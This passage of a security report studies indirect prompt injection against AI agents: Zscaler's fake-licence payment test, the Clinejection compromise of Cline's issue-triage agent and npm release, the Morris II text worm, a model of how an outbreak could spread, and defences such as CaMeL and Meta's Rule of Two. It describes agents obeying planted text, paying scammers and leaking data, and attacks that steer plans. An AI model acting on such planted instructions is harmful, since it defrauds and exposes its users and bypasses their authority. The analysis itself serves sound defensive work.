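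Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July, describes two scams. In one, fake software documentation tells coding agents they need to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler built an agent that could make payments, gave it no spending limit and sent it to the page in a closed test environment. The agent paid when it ran on four of the 26 models tested. The other scam is a copy of a cryptocurrency website, with text telling AI readers that it is the real one. Two models judged the copy to be genuine in some conditions, but none did when they could compare it with the official site.

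Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", although no real money moved in its tests. The payment scam's cryptocurrency address had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam asks for, so Zscaler suspects the payments came from earlier attacks. The page also shows the payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the requested amount wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

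OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, overstates the reported harm. It describes the two campaigns as "resulting in financial losses", but Zscaler hadn't identified anyone who lost money through an agent. Adding up such reports would also count some attackers twice, because a fake running blog in Unit 42's list is among the sites that Zscaler links to the payment scam.

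Check Point, another security company, measured traffic instead of web pages. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) records a roughly fivefold rise in detections of long malicious prompts between March and May. In May, these detections reached nearly 1 percent of everything the company observed. Detections of short malicious prompts stayed about the same. Long prompts often contain documents, web pages or the output of other tools, so Check Point sees the rise as a sign that indirect prompt injection is becoming a practical threat.

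That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Check Point notes that agents were processing more outside content as companies adopted them. The agents would then encounter more planted text even if attackers planted no more than before. Some detections may also be of harmless text, since Google found that most web text resembling prompt injection was research or teaching material. Check Point, which sells detection, cites the academic count as evidence that these attacks are now routine, although only 13 of those 15,387 instructions were attempts to obtain secrets.

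Criminals seem interested in indirect prompt injection. Tarre (2026) reported in July, in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, that the security company Proofpoint had found tools for it advertised on closed criminal forums. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the sellers offer prompts hidden in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations for $150 a month. If the tools work, someone who can't devise an attack can rent one for very little.

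But an advertisement isn't evidence of a sale, and neither is an exploit broker's published offer. AI products have disappointed criminals before. According to Check Point, users of WormGPT and similar chatbots found them technically weak, and most serious criminals went back to misusing ordinary commercial models.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers run in a code editor or from the command line. The public can report problems with it on GitHub by opening an "issue", a message with a title and a description. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to read each new issue and respond. This was a triggered agent, because anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.

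In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) writes that he found the weakness within days. He tested an attack on his own copy of the project, and the model followed the planted instructions every time. On 1 January he reported the problem through GitHub's private channel and by email. He followed up three times over the next five weeks without getting a useful answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, according to its *Postmortem* (2026).

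By then someone else had probably broken in. Khan had noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly test releases between 31 January and 3 February. The failures looked like traces of a tool he had published to demonstrate this kind of attack. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed him, claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline's software. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced all its credentials and found no unauthorised releases.

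Programmers install Cline's command-line version from npm, a public registry, and Cline publishes there using a token, which is a password for a program. While replacing its tokens, Cline had deleted the wrong one. It checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token wasn't listed there and still worked. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0.

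The only change from the previous version was that the new one also installed OpenClaw, the personal agent that Zhao and colleagues attacked in their test with live accounts. Cline calls the addition benign because OpenClaw is legitimate software. But users hadn't agreed to have another agent on their machines, and OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the release as containing malicious code. Whoever had the token could have added something much worse.

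Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads from the company StepSecurity. The number of people affected is unknown and probably lower, since one person can download a program several times and automated systems download it too. Cline's code editor extensions, which account for most of the five million installations it has advertised, were not affected. They might have been if Cline had also failed to replace their credentials.

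Several separate boundaries had to fail before a stranger's message could end in a tampered release:

| Boundary | How it failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Between strangers and the agent | Anyone could start the agent, and an issue's title became part of its instructions | Cline removed the agent |
| Between reading and acting | An agent that sorted messages could also run commands | Cline removed the agent and plans tighter limits for any successor |
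| Between public messages and releases | The agent's job shared stored files with the job that built nightly releases | Cline stopped its release jobs from using the shared files |
| Between test and official releases | Credentials for test releases could also publish official ones | Cline replaced the credentials |
| Between old and new credentials | Cline deleted the wrong npm token | Cline revoked the right one |

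The Hacker News adds that Cline changed how it publishes on npm, so the release system now proves its identity through GitHub. None of these repairs makes a model less likely to follow instructions from strangers. Cline had also required a maintainer's approval for official releases, but anyone with the token could publish without that approval.

It's reasonable to infer that the attacker obtained the publishing token through the agent, because the odd failures appeared while the agent was running and in the part of the system that Khan had warned about. But the public evidence establishes only that the agent was exploitable and that someone obtained a token and used it. Khan calls the agent the most obvious route but says he can't be sure, and Cline's account doesn't identify an issue that hijacked the agent.

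The weakness also existed outside Cline. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that Aikido Security had described the same pattern in December 2025 and demonstrated it on a Google project, which Google fixed within four days. Cline took 39 days from Khan's report to fix its own flaw, and did so only because he made it public.

### How one failure could reach many agents

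In a correlated failure, many systems fail together because they share a weakness. At Cline, one hijacked agent may have led to thousands of downloads of a tampered program through ordinary software distribution, without having to influence any other agent.

**Shared models** could more directly cause many agents to fail at once. In Zscaler's payment test, four of 26 models paid. Suppose 10,000 agents with the same tools visit the page used in that test. If they are spread evenly over the 26 models, about 1,540 of them pay and the scammer collects roughly $4,600. If the four vulnerable models run only 1 percent of the agents, 100 pay, compared with 6,000 if they run 60 percent. The damage therefore depends more on how many people use the vulnerable models than on how many models are vulnerable. A single company with a large market share could also expose all its customers at once by releasing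 a model that is less resistant to attacks than its predecessor.

An attack could also spread through **shared connectors**, because one popular connector can link thousands of assistants to the same outside service. Check Point reviewed 10,000 servers that use MCP, the standard for plugging in tools, and found security weaknesses in 40 percent. An attacker may not be able to exploit them all, and many of these servers may have few users. A flaw in the standard itself would be more serious, since products built on it could inherit the flaw and no single company could repair them all. SmarterArticles reports that the security company OX Security announced such a flaw in April 2026, and that Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that the behaviour was intentional.

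Many coding agents also automatically read and trust certain settings files when they open a project. Check Point found flaws in Claude Code that let an outsider exploit this. Anthropic fixed them, but Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot trust project files in a similar way. Months later, a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another) planted itself in Claude Code and other coding tools as it spread. Another worm, GlassWorm, copied itself into MCP packages in more than 150 code repositories.

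These worms show that an outbreak can spread through tools for agents. But they were programs, so they don't show that one agent will pass hostile text to the next.

**Agents that write to one another** could in principle spread an attack. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a laboratory worm called Morris II, named after the worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that they had built for the experiment from models of the time. An assistant that processed a hostile email could leak personal data or send spam, and could copy the hostile text into its own messages to other assistants. The experiment showed that a worm could consist of text that models copy. We can't tell from it how far such a worm would spread among today's products, which use different models and have more protections.

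Epidemiologists use a simple calculation that helps here. Suppose a hijacked agent writes to *m* people. A share *a* of them have an agent that reads incoming mail and can send messages without approval, and each of those agents has a chance *p* of obeying the text and passing it on. The average number of new agents that each hijacked agent infects is:

*R* = *m* × *a* × *p*

An outbreak can keep growing only if *R* is above 1. If *m* is 100 and *a* is 20 percent, each hijacked agent reaches 20 others that could pass the text on. The values of *m* and *a* are invented, but the lowest and highest success rates from Gray Swan's competition can stand in for *p*. At the lowest rate, 0.5 percent, *R* is 0.1 and the outbreak dies out almost at once. At the highest, 8.5 percent, *R* is 1.7, and the tenth round of infections would contain about 200 agents for every one at the start.

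The competition's attackers didn't have to make their text copy itself. That extra requirement should lower *p*, although a skilled attacker might still beat the competition's average. The calculation also assumes that each message reaches new people, but colleagues at a firm like Ana's mostly write to one another.

### What would slow an outbreak

Small differences in permissions can decide whether an outbreak grows. If half of those 20 agents had to ask a person before sending, *R* would fall from 1.7 to 0.85 and the outbreak would shrink, even if the models were no better at resisting the text. This assumes that people would refuse to send the copies, which isn't true of anyone who approves every request. Differences between models also limit the spread. In Zscaler's test, 22 of 26 models didn't pay, so text that worked on one assistant would often fail on the next.

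Makers can also block the text on their own servers, but whether they have time depends on what triggers the agents. Ten rounds of infection take ten days if agents read mail once a day, but less than two hours if they react to each message within ten minutes. Cline's 30-minute response would be fast enough to help, but it followed a public warning, and Microsoft took five months to repair EchoLeak. A central fix also wouldn't reach copies of OpenClaw on people's own machines until they updated them, and Check Point reports that thousands of OpenClaw control panels are open to the internet.

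Google, Khodayari and colleagues, Unit 42 and Zscaler each searched public web pages and found no outbreak in which agents passed hostile text to one another. This is only slightly reassuring, because such a worm would travel mainly through private mailboxes and chats. People would probably notice a large outbreak from the number of messages it produced, but a small one might look like a few strange emails.

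For now, a tampered update or connector seems more likely to cause a large failure than a worm made of text. Worms made of ordinary code already spread through developers' tools, and an update runs on every machine that installs it, while planted text has to succeed against each agent separately.

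## Which defences change the risk, and what do they cost?

Defenders can change three terms in the attacker's break-even rule. Training and filters lower *p*, the chance that an agent follows hostile text. Limits on the agent's actions lower *V*, the value of a successful attack. Logs and monitoring lower *N*, because a maker that notices an attack early can block it before it reaches many targets.

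In the invented campaign of 1,000 emails, each success had to be worth $4,000. Halving *p* or *N* would raise that to $8,000. An attacker can offset a lower *p* by sending more email, but that won't help if the assistant has no way to send Ana's price list to a stranger. Limits on actions are therefore more dependable than training or filters, though they also take away more of an agent's usefulness.

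### Lowering the chance that the agent obeys

Developers train models to give outside text less authority, mark that text so the model can recognise it, and run filters that look for planted instructions. David C expects such methods to make attacks harder, but is wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can keep rewording an attack.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested two of Meta's filters on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause. One claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to act, while the other only made a request. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1.

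This test was hard for the filters because Meta trained them to recognise typical attack wording, which neither version contained, and because they received only the email, not what the user had allowed. But an attacker can also avoid typical wording.

Training did worse in the same study. The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained further to resist prompt injection. The user had asked only for a summary, so neither model should have sent anything. When the email claimed authority, Llama sent a reply 54 percent of the time and SecAlign 88 percent. On a separate set of 4,300 ordinary attacks, neither model sent anything, but Llama warned the user in about 90 percent of cases and SecAlign in about 55 percent. These results cover one training method on one fairly old model, so they show that training against familiar attacks can make other behaviour worse,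 but not that it usually does.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, assumes that a model reading hostile text may follow instructions in it, so the design gives that model no access to tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads.

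Suppose Ana writes, "Send the paper supplier the copy of last month's order they asked for."

1. The planning model receives Ana's request and a description of the tools, but none of her email. It writes a short program: find the supplier's latest email, get the reply address from it, find last month's order, and send the order to that address.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. Only the interpreter can use the tools.
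3. To get the address, the interpreter gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with a label that records where it came from and who may see it. The planning model never sees the answer.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks the labels against rules that the firm has set. One rule might be that orders can go only to addresses on the supplier list.

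If the email contains an instruction to send the price list as well, the reading model may follow it, but that model can't send anything and the program has no step that sends the price list. The attacker can still get the reading model to return a false address. Willison's two models alone wouldn't prevent that, so CaMeL adds the labels and rules.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) credits CaMeL with fully enforcing both protections, which control what actions happen and what data goes into them. It gives only partial credit to DRIFT, a similar design that uses a model for some of the checks, because an attacker who adapts may be able to fool that model too.

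### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues measured CaMeL's protection and its cost in systems where one agent delegates work to others (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, October 2026). They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The last column shows their extension of CaMeL, multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
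| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL helped the older, capable models most. Attacks on Flash Lite succeeded at a low rate without CaMeL, but that may only be because the model is weak. It completed just 28 percent of the harmless tasks, and carrying out an attacker's task also takes some skill.

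In a test on 112 multi-step professional tasks with no attacks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. A firm that uses the best models with Multi-CaMeL would therefore complete roughly 14 fewer tasks in every 100. That is a large loss for GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack in the test anyway, and a more reasonable one for GPT-4.1.

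Much of CaMeL's performance loss comes from having to write the program before any results are available, whereas an ordinary agent looks at a search result and then decides what to do with it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of what every tool returns to get reasonable performance.

The performance loss is larger for agents that operate a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. Each plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four for an agent that uses ordinary tools. The design kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

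Foerster and colleagues point out that designs like CaMeL struggle when the untrusted text specifies the steps. If Ana says "do whatever the supplier's email asks", the planner can't write a program without reading the email. For a triggered agent, someone would have to turn the standing instruction into a list of cases: send a copy if the supplier asks for an order, draft a reply if the email offers a discount, and leave everything else for Ana. This is more work than typing "deal with supplier emails", but it also gets Ana to decide what she wants.

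### How an attack can still get through

Fixing the plan in advance doesn't stop an attacker from influencing which part of it runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their tests, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already had a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The researchers tried using other software or a second model to check what the reading model saw, but found ways around both checks.

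Labels and rules are less useful when an agent works by clicking, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. A rule can forbid sending a private file to a stranger, but the same click might log in, delete something or open a website.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap in systems with several agents. In their demonstration, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, a second sent a summary to a colleague, and a third coordinated them. CaMeL protected all three. But the coordinating agent put the summary, which included a planted instruction, into its message to the sending agent. The sending agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers then proved that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately cannot guarantee the safety of such a system if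 any tool returns untrusted data.

Multi-CaMeL fixes this by splitting every message that agents send each other into instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions.

CaMeLoT (2026) checks the whole program before any of it runs. For example, if a firm requires approval before shutting off a computer, CaMeLoT can reject a plan that leaves out the approval and report the omission to the planner. The check is cautious, so it may also reject some safe plans. *PACE* (2026) describes an older design, RTBAS, that asks the user when software can't establish that a step is safe. This allows more tasks to go ahead, but it depends on the user paying attention to the question.

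### The Rule of Two

CaMeL requires a new kind of agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule that a developer can apply to an existing one. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy input;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to check them.

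The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but [C] also covers actions that don't send data out, such as deleting files. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

Meta's example for the rule is an assistant that reads incoming email, searches the mailbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties. To apply the rule, a developer can remove [A] by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, [B] by keeping it away from private data, or [C] by letting it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

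Ana's assistant has the same abilities. Suppose her firm gets 40 supplier emails a day, 30 from known suppliers and 10 from strangers. Answering one by hand takes three minutes and checking a draft takes half a minute. (All these figures are invented.)

| Design | What the assistant can do | Ana's time per day | What a hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Read everything and send without asking | None | Get private files sent to a stranger |
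| Without [A] | Read and answer mail from known suppliers only | 30 minutes answering strangers | Work as before, if it comes from a known supplier's hacked account |
| Without [B] | Answer anyone, but see no other email, calendar or files | Up to two hours, since many replies need the files | Get a false or embarrassing reply sent |
| Without [C] | Read everything and write drafts, but send nothing and open no web addresses | 20 minutes checking drafts | Put false information in a draft, or get data out if Ana approves without looking |

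Removing [B] makes little sense for Ana, because she wants the assistant to find orders and invoices. The best arrangement is probably for one assistant to answer the 30 known suppliers on its own and another to draft replies to the 10 strangers. Ana then spends five minutes a day checking the drafts.

The split works only if the two assistants are properly separate. Ana's mailbox contains old messages from strangers, so the assistant that sends without asking must search only mail from known suppliers. It also needs its own memory, because Meta's rule covers a single session and a note saved from a stranger's email can remain in memory after that session ends.

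The developer also has to account for every way the assistant can send data out. An assistant that can't send email but can load a picture from any address still has [C], as EchoLeak showed. Sender names are easy to fake, so "known supplier" has to mean an address that the mail system has verified.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover false information in an answer, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. It also says the rule suits background tasks poorly, because asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective. This is a serious limitation for agents that work overnight, although Ana's drafts can wait until Monday morning. If an agent has to respond to a failing server at 3 a.m. without waiting for a person, its developer would have to restrict what it reads or which repairs it can make.

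David C passes on a simpler principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges while processing somebody's text than that person has. A stranger can ask Ana's firm for its public catalogue but can't open its files, so an assistant shouldn't be able to open them while reading the stranger's email. Ordinary access controls don't achieve this, because the assistant signs in as Ana. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

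### Finding harm sooner

Logs can help detect an attack before it succeeds. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early sign. The product's maker can notice this more easily than Ana because it can compare thousands of customers. But if an attacker practises on a private copy of the agent, those attempts won't appear in the maker's logs.

Monitoring an agent by storing everything it reads creates another collection of private data to protect. A small firm would probably get more use from a few specific alerts than from a complete log that nobody has time to read. For example, the mail system could alert Ana whenever the assistant sends an attachment to a new address.

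False memories are especially hard to monitor. Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting across sessions, so there is little evidence about which defences work against them. Chu also argues that a check on one part of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another part. If so, a filter on incoming email won't find a false note that is already in memory.

### What carries over from phones

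Apple's BlastDoor sandbox and its limits on file formats made attacks on iPhones harder but did not end them. A defence can therefore be well worth having even if some attackers get past it.

Sandboxing transfers well from conventional software to AI agents. An attacker may take over CaMeL's reading model but can reach very little from there, much like an attacker who takes over an image decoder inside BlastDoor. Both kinds of sandbox can also leave a path unprotected. FORCEDENTRY exploited a step that ran outside BlastDoor, and the attack on several CaMeL agents used a message from one agent to another.

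Reducing what strangers can reach only partly works for AI assistants. Ana can disconnect services she doesn't use and limit which senders her assistant reads, much as Apple blocked obscure image formats, but she can't block plain language, which can also carry an attack.

David C points out that language models have no internal counterpart to the memory tagging built into phone chips, but CaMeL enforces a similar separation in the software around the model.

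CaMeL may also add less work for attackers than BlastDoor did on phones. Escaping BlastDoor takes another exploit, which can mean weeks of work by rare specialists, while steering a CaMeL agent might take only a convincing false statement. But an attacker who steers the agent gets only what the plan and the rules allow, while one who escapes BlastDoor may get everything on the phone.

### The argument that agents may always fall for it

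Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better separation between instructions and data won't be enough. In their example, someone emails to request a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent can recognise this as a claim by an outsider, but it still needs to know whether the claim is true.

The argument has four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context: who is asking, who will receive the result, whose data it involves, what kind of information or action it is, and on what authority. This comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum.
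2. Useful agents have to act on some claims in outside content. An agent that ignored every emailed approval would also ignore the genuine ones.
3. The agent can't verify all such claims when it has to decide.
4. An attacker can make a false claim that looks the same to the agent as a true one.

If an agent cannot distinguish a situation with a genuine approval from one with a forged approval, it must act with the same probability, *q*, in both. It then carries out a share *q* of the attacks and blocks a share 1 − *q* of the genuine requests. These two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one raises the other. For example, an agent that acts on 10 percent of these messages pays one in ten forged refunds and blocks nine in ten genuine ones.

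If the premises hold, any fixed rule will either miss some attacks of this kind or block some legitimate work, so a fully autonomous agent always faces this trade-off. More training wouldn't remove it, because the agent would still lack a fact about the world.

In the researchers' tests of such attacks, an attacking model had up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios to revise an email so that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would send a reply the user hadn't authorised. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for the original emails. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates from 63 percent on GPT-5.4 to 93 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. The agent usually failed by mistaking an outsider's claim about the user for the user's own instruction.

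#### Replies

Newer models resist attacks better. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attack cases in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, while more than a third succeeded against GPT-4.1. But the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating zero successes there as immunity. The result is also compatible with a true success rate of 0.4 percent, which would give an attacker an 87 percent chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts. Even resisting every planted instruction wouldn't answer the argument, because a more capable model has no more access to the department head's real decision than a less capable one.

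A better reply is that restricting actions doesn't require perfect detection. If Ana's assistant can't pay refunds, a forged email can't make it pay one, even if the forgery goes undetected. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian could object that this blocks genuine refunds too, but the assistant can pass requests to Ana, so a genuine refund is usually only delayed. If a forged refund costs the firm $3,000 and delaying a genuine one costs $20, the assistant should pay without asking only if fewer than about 0.7 percent of such requests are forged (20 ÷ 3,020).

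Firms can also make more claims verifiable. Instead of trusting an email that mentions an approval, the assistant could look for the approval in the accounting system, where outsiders can't write. Companies already have their staff check claims this way, because people can't recognise a good forgery either.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept much of this. They say identity checks, outside records or a question to the user can settle particular cases, and they recommend systems in which ordinary software verifies claims for the model. They also say their proof doesn't show that indistinguishable situations will always exist, since that depends on what the agent can check. So the "always" in the title goes further than the proof. The remaining dispute is about how often an agent will have to act on something it can neither check nor ask about. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect this to become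 more common as agents become fully autonomous, but that is partly up to the people who deploy them.

Clear instructions also helped. In one test, agents received emails that combined a permitted request with one the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.4 wrongly contacted an outsider in 34 percent of cases, and GPT-5.2 did so in 65 percent. When the user added a sentence saying that external messages needed sign-off, those rates fell to zero and 12 percent. The sentence takes almost no effort to write, but nobody was trying to deceive the agents in this test.

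### What governments advise

The newest US document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), sets out ten voluntary practices, including monitoring agents, securing the monitors, keeping evidence and shutting down unwanted activity. It is mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. It defines an incident as something an agent does without direction from its operator or an attacker, which excludes prompt injection, but its monitoring and shutdown controls would help there too.

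The UK's NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Formal guidance will replace it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency tells organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into the model. For riskier uses, it recommends a sandbox, network connections that are blocked unless someone has allowed them, and short-lived credentials. Organisations should also be able to halt an agent immediately. In May, the NCSC said that an agent is not ready for deployment if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

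NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (1 May 2026) is joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in New Zealand, the US, Canada and the UK. The agencies recommend input filters, minimal permissions, separate domains for high-risk agents, and logs that agents can't alter. They also want people to approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

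They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out an assistant with access to Ana's mailbox and much of what AI companies now sell to offices. Few firms are likely to follow it that strictly, but it is a reasonable default for an agent that has all three of Meta's properties and whose actions nobody checks.

In a January 2026 notice, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) named hijacking among the risks to agents and asked for information on how to measure and improve their security. David C advised in December 2025 that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after its builders have limited what the agent can do.
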